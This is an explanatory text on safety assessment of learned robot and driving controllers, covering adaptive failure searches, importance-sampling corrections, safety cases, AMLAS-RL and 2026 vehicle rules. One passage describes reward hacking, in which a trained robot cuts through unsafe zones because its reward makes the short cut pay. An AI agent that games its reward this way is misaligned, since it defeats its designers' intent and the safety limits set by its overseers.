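If a pallet blocks the goal completely, the delivery robot cannot finish, but it can still stop safely. A safety test should therefore check whether any controller could have avoided harm, not whether any could have completed the delivery. An unavoidable collision that could happen in real use still counts towards the pfs, even if it provides no information about how to improve the controller.

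Errors in the simulation can produce false discoveries too. In Liang and colleagues' tests, the driving system Autoware sometimes failed to detect stationary or slow vehicles and hit them. They note that this matches a known issue between Autoware and CARLA, the simulator they used. Some of these crashes may therefore be poor evidence of how Autoware would behave in a real car. PToP can also create artefacts. When Liang and colleagues raised τ from 1 to 5, the road users collapsed into one region and stacked on top of one another.

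A search that rewards failures will keep returning to an error like this because the error reliably produces them. Before counting a failure as a discovery, a tester should replay it, check that the objects and movements are physically possible, and reproduce a sample of failures in another simulator or on a test track. Liang and colleagues asked 30 experienced drivers to rate the realism of 12 videos. The median rating was neutral or better for every video, although some drivers objected to constant lane changes. Testers can use such ratings to identify strange traffic, but not to check whether a simulated sensor behaves like a real one.

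### Parameters the generator does not have

A search can only find scenarios that the generator can represent. PToP adjusts the positions and headings of road users, all of which start at rest. The hopping robot's conditions differ only in where it starts. Hodge and colleagues' language model may have been trained on text about flour spills, but their scenario format contains only obstacles and tiles, so a spill in the text description would not appear in the simulator.

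The generator may lack the parameter that would reveal goal misgeneralization, such as the colour of the obstacles. The developer then has to extend the generator. Hodge and colleagues' format could also include weather and moving objects, but the simulator would have to model them.

### Why a search does not measure the failure rate

In the aircraft tests, treating a search as a random sample would overestimate how often the controller fails. In 100,000 tests of the same controller, the failure rate was about 0.36% with random testing, 0.80% with MDPFuzz and 0.97% with DiCriTest. The random tests estimate how often the controller fails when all parameter values are equally likely. The other two rates also depend on how well each search found failures. The random result is not the pfs either, because some parameter values occur more often than others in flight.

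A search that finds no failures does not justify the usual zero-failure bound either, because its runs are not random draws from the operational profile. The runs also depend on one another, because after a failure the generator creates similar scenarios that are likely to fail for the same reason.

Adaptive training distorts the log in a similar way. FGE spends 88% of its episodes on conditions that its classifier has not yet classified as solvable. As the agent improves, the conditions it has mastered leave this group, so the logged success rate could stay low throughout training. To avoid this problem, So and colleagues score every method on conditions drawn from the original distribution.

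### Correcting for the generator's choices

If the generator can report the probability with which it selected each scenario, an assessor can correct for its choices. The correction is a form of importance sampling in which the selection probabilities change during the test:

$$\widehat{\text{pfs}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\frac{Op(x_t)}{g_t(x_t)}\,I(x_t)$$

*Op* and *I* are the weight and the failure indicator from the definition of pfs, and *g_t*(*x_t*) is the probability with which the generator selected scenario *x_t* in run *t*. The generator may use all earlier results to choose *g_t*. Given those results, the expected value of each term is

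$$\int g_t(x)\,\frac{Op(x)}{g_t(x)}\,I(x)\,dx=\int Op(x)\,I(x)\,dx=\text{pfs}$$

The estimate is therefore correct on average if the controller stays fixed, the assessor sets the number of runs in advance, and *g_t* is above zero wherever the robot could fail in real use.

Suppose pallets half block the goal in 1% of deliveries, but after some early failures the generator includes them in half of the next 10,000 runs. The robot fails in 1,500 of the 5,000 pallet runs and in 5 of the other 5,000. The uncorrected failure rate is about 15%. Each pallet run has a weight of 0.01/0.5, or 0.02, and each of the others has a weight of 0.99/0.5, or 1.98. The corrected estimate is (1,500 × 0.02 + 5 × 1.98)/10,000, or about 0.4%.

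Very large weights make the estimate unreliable. If the generator selects a scenario at one thousandth of its real frequency, a failure in that scenario has a weight of 1,000. In a test of 10,000 runs, that single failure adds ten percentage points to the estimated pfs.

The assessor can prevent this by drawing a fixed share ε of the runs from the operational profile and letting the search choose the rest. No weight can then exceed 1/ε. FGE's training mixture has the same structure and draws 2% of its conditions from the original distribution. In a test with that mixture, no weight could exceed 50 if the original distribution matched real use.

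The same idea gives a bound when there are no failures. Whatever the search does, every run has a probability of at least ε × pfs of failing. After *n* runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound is therefore about

$$\text{pfs}\le\frac{3}{\varepsilon n}$$

With 10,000 runs, the bound is 1.5% if ε is 2%, 0.06% if ε is 50%, and 0.03% if all the runs are random. In the worst case, the search runs contribute nothing to the bound, because they may cover only scenarios where the robot never fails.

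Many generators cannot supply the probability of generating each scenario, which the correction needs. DiCriTest can reach the same scenario by modifying any of many earlier ones, and its collection of scenarios keeps changing. A language model can describe one layout in many ways, and revisions after criticism make the probability even harder to calculate.

### A separate random test set

The assessor can avoid these calculations by running a separate set of scenarios, drawn at random from the operational profile, and not using the results to guide the search or train the controller. Of 10,000 runs, for example, 7,000 could go to the search and 3,000 to the random set. If the robot completes all 3,000 random runs without a failure, the 95% bound on its pfs is 0.1%, no matter how the search chose its scenarios.

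The search may still find many failures in the same robot. Suppose it finds 40, all with a fallen sack beside a narrow doorway, and the robot fails in 30% of random scenarios of that type. If one delivery in 5,000 is like this, these scenarios add 0.006 percentage points to the pfs, which is well within the bound. The developer may want to repair the fault anyway, especially if people often stand near that doorway. The assessor has to test the controller again after any retraining, using 3,000 new random scenarios if the old ones or their results influenced the repair.

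## Using diversity evidence in a safety argument

An assessor has to decide whether the training log, coverage scores and test results justify deploying the delivery robot. Developers usually present their argument for deployment in a *safety case*. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's commentary on new United Nations rules, describes a safety case as a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough for the market. The developer makes a main claim, divides it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. The assessor then looks for claims that the evidence does not support.

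### Where training variety enters

The main claim for the delivery robot might be that it fails in at most one in 1,000 deliveries in a particular warehouse. About 3,000 failure-free runs in fresh random scenarios would support this at 95% confidence, but only if the scenarios follow the operational profile, the simulator behaves like the warehouse and the network has not changed since the test. Each condition is a smaller claim that needs its own evidence. For the simulator, Zhao and colleagues propose Risk Estimation Fidelity, which compares the outcomes of synthetic and real tests.

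Variety in the training scenarios gives the assessor a reason to expect that the robot will cope with layouts it has never encountered. It does not establish an upper limit on the failure rate unless the developer also calculates something like a PAC-Bayes bound.

Evidence of diverse training matters most where there are few test results. Suppose only 20 test runs have a half-blocked goal and the robot passes all of them. Its failure rate in such layouts could still be as high as 14%. Training doesn't change that limit, but if the robot trained on thousands of different half-blocked goals, the true rate is probably lower. If it trained on none, the assessor should ask for more tests.

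### Four properties of training data

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems) is a method for building the part of a safety case that concerns a learned component. It has six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data management, training, verification and deployment. Each stage produces an argument and the evidence for it, and the developer may have to return to an earlier stage after a failure.

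AMLAS addresses supervised learning. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to reinforcement learning as AMLAS-RL. The adaptation keeps AMLAS's four properties of good data but applies them to the simulator and how the agent trains in it.

| Property | Example from supervised learning | Meaning for a simulated robot |
|---|---|---|
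| Relevance | Training photos come from the same camera model as the finished system uses | Simulated sensor readings resemble those of the real robot |
| Accuracy | Three experts check each label on a skin image | The simulator reproduces real dynamics |
| Balance | A weather model gets roughly equal data from all 12 months | Training encourages exploration and revisits states where appropriate |
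| Completeness | A security camera's data include day and night | The simulator covers the operating environment |

Balance and completeness concern variety, which is of little use without the other two. A robot trained on ten thousand different layouts with the wrong floor friction learns to brake at the wrong moment in all of them.

Balanced training data may not match the operational profile. If the assessor tests with the same mix of scenarios, the results need to be weighted to match that profile before they can support a claim about the pfs.

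### Three plans instead of a dataset

In supervised learning, developers can assemble the data before training begins. A reinforcement-learning agent's actions determine which states it meets next, so there is no fixed dataset to inspect. AMLAS-RL therefore asks for three plans:

- The training plan covers the simulator, how episodes start and end, and what the developers record.
- The internal test plan describes how the developers will evaluate the trained controller.
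- The verification plan describes how an independent team will look for conditions in which the finished controller fails.

The developers do not see the verification plan while they build the controller, so they cannot tune it to those tests. This does not protect against errors in a simulator that the developers and the verification team both use.

Developers can only partly control variety through the training plan. Imrie and colleagues acknowledge that the reward function, which developers design after the data stage, also influences which states the agent explores. A robot that soon learns to keep well away from obstacles will get little practice near them, even if the layouts vary widely.

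### A robot among unsafe zones

Imrie and colleagues demonstrate the method on a simulated wheeled robot that delivers goods. Its surroundings contain one obstacle and eight unsafe zones, which could damage the goods if the robot stays in them too long. The robot has 48 range sensors and enough energy for 250 time steps. The three safety requirements are:

- The robot reaches the goal before its energy runs out in at least 60% of missions.
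- It spends no more than 20 steps in unsafe zones.
- It hits the obstacle in at most 10% of missions.

The training plan began with 500 episodes and in each one placed every object at random, with all free positions equally likely. The developers then ran 1,000 random trials. The verification team ran 500 more, plus 250 in which the robot started only 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle. It also used 5,000 further trials to build a simplified mathematical model of the robot's behaviour and calculated the same quantities from the model.

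| | Requirement | Internal test, 1,000 trials | Random starts, 500 trials | Starts near the obstacle, 250 trials | Model from 5,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average steps in unsafe zones | At most 20 in a mission | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 | 17.52 |
| Hit the obstacle | At most 10% | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

Imrie and colleagues conclude that the robot meets its requirements in general but fails the first two when it starts near the obstacle. They advise the developers to return to the data stage and reconsider all three plans.

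The extra 250 trials were a good idea because the random trials showed no sign of this problem. But the paper's conclusions about both the failures and the passes are stronger than its results support.

### How firm the success rates are

With 250 trials, the standard error of the success rate is about three percentage points. A robot with a true success rate of 60% would score 57.6% or lower in roughly one test out of four, so these trials do not establish a shortfall near the obstacle.

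The trials with random starts don't establish a pass either. The 95% interval around 60.8% runs from about 56.5% to 65.1%, so the true rate could easily be below the required 60%. If the true rate is 60.4%, it would take around 40,000 random trials to show with 95% confidence that it exceeds 60%. A developer in this position would do better to improve the robot than to keep testing it.

The collision results are stronger evidence. With random starts, the 95% upper limit on the collision rate is about 7.4%, well within the requirement. With starts near the obstacle, the limit is about 11%, so this smaller test does not establish whether the requirement is met. The internal test's collision rate of 7.56% must contain an error, because 1,000 trials cannot produce 75.6 collisions.

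The success requirement also does not specify which missions it covers. If it applies to all missions together, a 57.6% success rate in one uncommon class might not violate it. A safety case should specify whether each limit applies to the overall average or to every class.

### An average against a limit for each mission

Time in unsafe zones is the stronger warning. It averaged 23.48 steps with starts near the obstacle, about 50% more than with random starts. Imrie and colleagues do not report how much this time varied between missions, but the standard deviation would have to be above roughly 50 steps for chance to plausibly explain the difference, and above about 33 steps for the true average near the obstacle to be 20 or less.

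The requirement, however, limits the time for each mission, not the average. The average could be 15.51 steps whether none of the 500 missions exceeded 20 steps or 369 of them did. The random trials therefore do not show that the robot meets this requirement, even in ordinary conditions. Near the obstacle, the average exceeded the limit, so some missions must have exceeded it too.

The remedy is to count the missions that exceed 20 steps. The requirement also needs an allowed frequency, such as one mission in 100, since no number of trials can show that something never happens.

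A robot trained on every kind of layout might still drive through unsafe zones, because the reward makes the short cut worthwhile. The penalty for each step in a zone is a hundredth of the penalty for a collision, and it does not change at the twentieth step. Under the University of York guidance on training data, developers should show separately that training avoids such side effects and *reward hacking*, in which an agent earns reward in a way its designers did not want.

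### What the 5,000 trials add

The model came from trials of the same controller, so its agreement with the random trials is not independent confirmation. The value of that agreement depends on how the team placed the objects in the trials that produced the model, which the paper does not specify.

The model's results fit more than one explanation. If a quarter of the 5,000 trials had started near the obstacle, the earlier figures would predict about 17.5 steps in unsafe zones, a 60% success rate and 6% collisions, all close to the model's results. Purely random placement could also have produced these results, with some error from the model's simplified description of each moment. That description includes only the robot's energy, its distances from the obstacle and the unsafe zones, and whether it is in a zone, has crashed or has arrived, so many different positions count as the same state.

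If the placement was random, the 5,000 trials are a larger sample of the same kind of scenario, and the team could simply have counted the successes. A model is more useful for questions that are hard to answer by counting, such as which sequences of states lead to a collision. The team's model could also have estimated how often a mission exceeds 20 steps, if its states had included a count of the steps taken.

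The printed formulas swap the codes for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle, so, read literally, they require a collision in at least 60% of missions. The reported results make sense only if the codes are switched back. An assessor should want this error corrected.

So far, only its designers have demonstrated AMLAS-RL, and only in this one simulated case. The case shows that a team can follow the process and that targeted tests can reveal a weakness, but not that the process produces safer robots than other methods.

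### Which driving rules are binding

Few of the official texts that mention scenario coverage were binding in October 2026. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) is law in the European Union and sets the procedures for approving the driving systems of fully automated vehicles. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) has published guidance on the regulation, and an appendix gives non-binding advice on how to comply through scenario generation and coverage.

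China published a mandatory standard for automated driving, GB 44721:2026, on 30 July 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that follows vehicle regulation, the standard applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later.

A United Nations forum adopted two further texts in June 2026. One is Regulation No. 185, for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals under a 1958 agreement. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, UN News (2026) expected the new rules to enter into force in about a month, but on 30 July the United Nations (2026) formally notified governments that they had six months to object to Regulation 185. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect around the end of January 2027. Until then it remains a draft.

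The other text is a global technical regulation under a 1998 agreement, to which the United States belongs. *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), from the American road safety regulator NHTSA, explains that each country decides whether to put all or part of it into national law. The regulation therefore does not bind manufacturers directly. NHTSA is also updating its own voluntary guidance on automated driving. GlobalAutoRegs gives July 2027 as the end of the comment period.

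### Coverage in the UN draft

Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes the provisions of Regulation 185 on coverage. They include the following:

- The manufacturer must explain how it identifies, generates and selects scenarios, including normal driving, critical situations and system failures.
- It must give the method, metrics and targets it uses to decide that coverage of the ODD and its boundaries is reasonable.
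- The assessor must check whether virtual, track and road tests together cover enough to support the safety case.
- Coverage can refer to the scenarios that go into a test or to the driving abilities that the vehicle demonstrates.

Foretellix, which sells software for measuring coverage, goes further than the provisions it quotes when it states that miles driven are not evidence. Under those provisions, a mileage total or a run count is insufficient by itself, but road trials remain one of the three kinds of test.

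Requiring a definition along with the score is sensible, because the score depends on how finely the developer divides the ODD. But the quoted provisions set no common division or minimum score, so coverage figures from two manufacturers may not be comparable. The lack of fixed requirements here fits the general approach of the UN texts. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's co-chair of the drafting group said the texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in use than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

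UN News also reports that a vehicle must perform at least as well as a competent human driver. To show this, a manufacturer needs a statistical argument as well as scenario coverage, because even full coverage leaves the failure rate unknown.

The draft guidance on the regulation creates no new obligations. Its proposed explanation of the provision on scenario selection, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), would encourage manufacturers to justify their choice of scenarios and the total number. The revised text no longer refers to statistical methods for assessing sample size.

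GlobalAutoRegs describes another proposal, which would let assessors request evidence on scenarios the manufacturer had not tested and change the ones it had tested. This could be especially useful for a learned controller that may have memorised its tests, although scenarios picked for their difficulty are not a random sample.

The rules for fully learned driving systems may still change. In October 2026, Japan proposed that the drafting group examine whether *end-to-end* systems, in which one AI model handles the whole driving task, need their own requirements. GlobalAutoRegs lists the concerns as limited insight into the model's decisions, poor reproducibility and difficulty finding the cause of an accident.

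International standards also cover the subject, but they bind a manufacturer only if a law or contract refers to them. BSI's *Road vehicles. Test scenarios for automated driving systems* describes a standard with methods for evaluating how well test cases cover the operational domain. According to BSI, a related framework for scenario-based safety evaluation applies only to limited-access highways.

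### Aviation

AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* reported in November 2025 that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) had opened its first regulatory proposal on AI to three months of public comment. The proposal imposes no duties. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to each area of aviation, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*.

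*Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) explains that, under EASA's approach, each machine-learning component must have its own ODD, which guides how developers select, collect and prepare the data. If the ODD for a learned landing system included wet runways, for example, developers would need data from wet runways. *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI-Based Applications Compatible to Future EASA Regulations* (2025) notes that EASA specifies properties of the ODD but gives developers no format or method for writing it.

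### A reporting template

There is no common format for reporting this evidence, so a developer can report six entries that let an assessor check which claims the runs support. The table shows these entries for the AMLAS-RL robot.

| Entry | The AMLAS-RL robot | What the entry supports |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct scenarios | Training: 500 random layouts planned at first. Verification: 500 random layouts and 250 with a start near the obstacle | In training, the expectation that the robot has not memorised a few layouts. In testing, the sample size for the failure rate |
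| Runs per scenario | One | How far the run count overstates the evidence. Repeats also show how often a failure occurs by chance in one scenario |
| Sampling method | All free positions equally likely; not stated for the 5,000 model trials | A claim about real use, if the method follows the operational profile or the assessor can correct for the difference |
| Coverage, with its definition | None reported | A claim that no listed condition or combination is missing |
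| Held-out results by class | Reached the goal: 304 of 500 with random starts, 144 of 250 near the obstacle | A limit on the failure rate in each class, and an overall limit if the shares of real use are known |
| Known gaps | Several obstacles at once; a physical robot; the number of missions over 20 steps in unsafe zones | The boundaries of the claim, and the next tests to run |

The developer should complete the first four entries separately for training and testing, because a single figure of 10,000 scenarios could mean 9,990 for training and ten for testing. The count also needs a rule for when two scenarios are distinct, such as a difference of at least ten centimetres in the obstacle's position.

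The AMLAS-RL team could have measured coverage by dividing the robot's starting distance from the obstacle into five bands, then splitting each band by whether an unsafe zone lay on the direct route to the goal. Counting the training episodes in each of these ten cells would have shown how much practice the robot had close to the obstacle, before the verification team found a problem there.

Results should be reported as counts, along with the version of the network, because a figure of 57.6% could come from 250 trials or 25,000. Zhao and colleagues add that the unit matters, since a probability of failure per scenario and a number of failures per hour or mile require different statistical models.

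For each known gap, the developer must decide whether to run more tests, retrain the robot or exclude the condition from the ODD. If the robot still does badly when it starts near an obstacle, the warehouse could require staff to clear half a metre around it before each mission. The safety case would then no longer have to cover those starts, but it would need evidence that staff clear the space.
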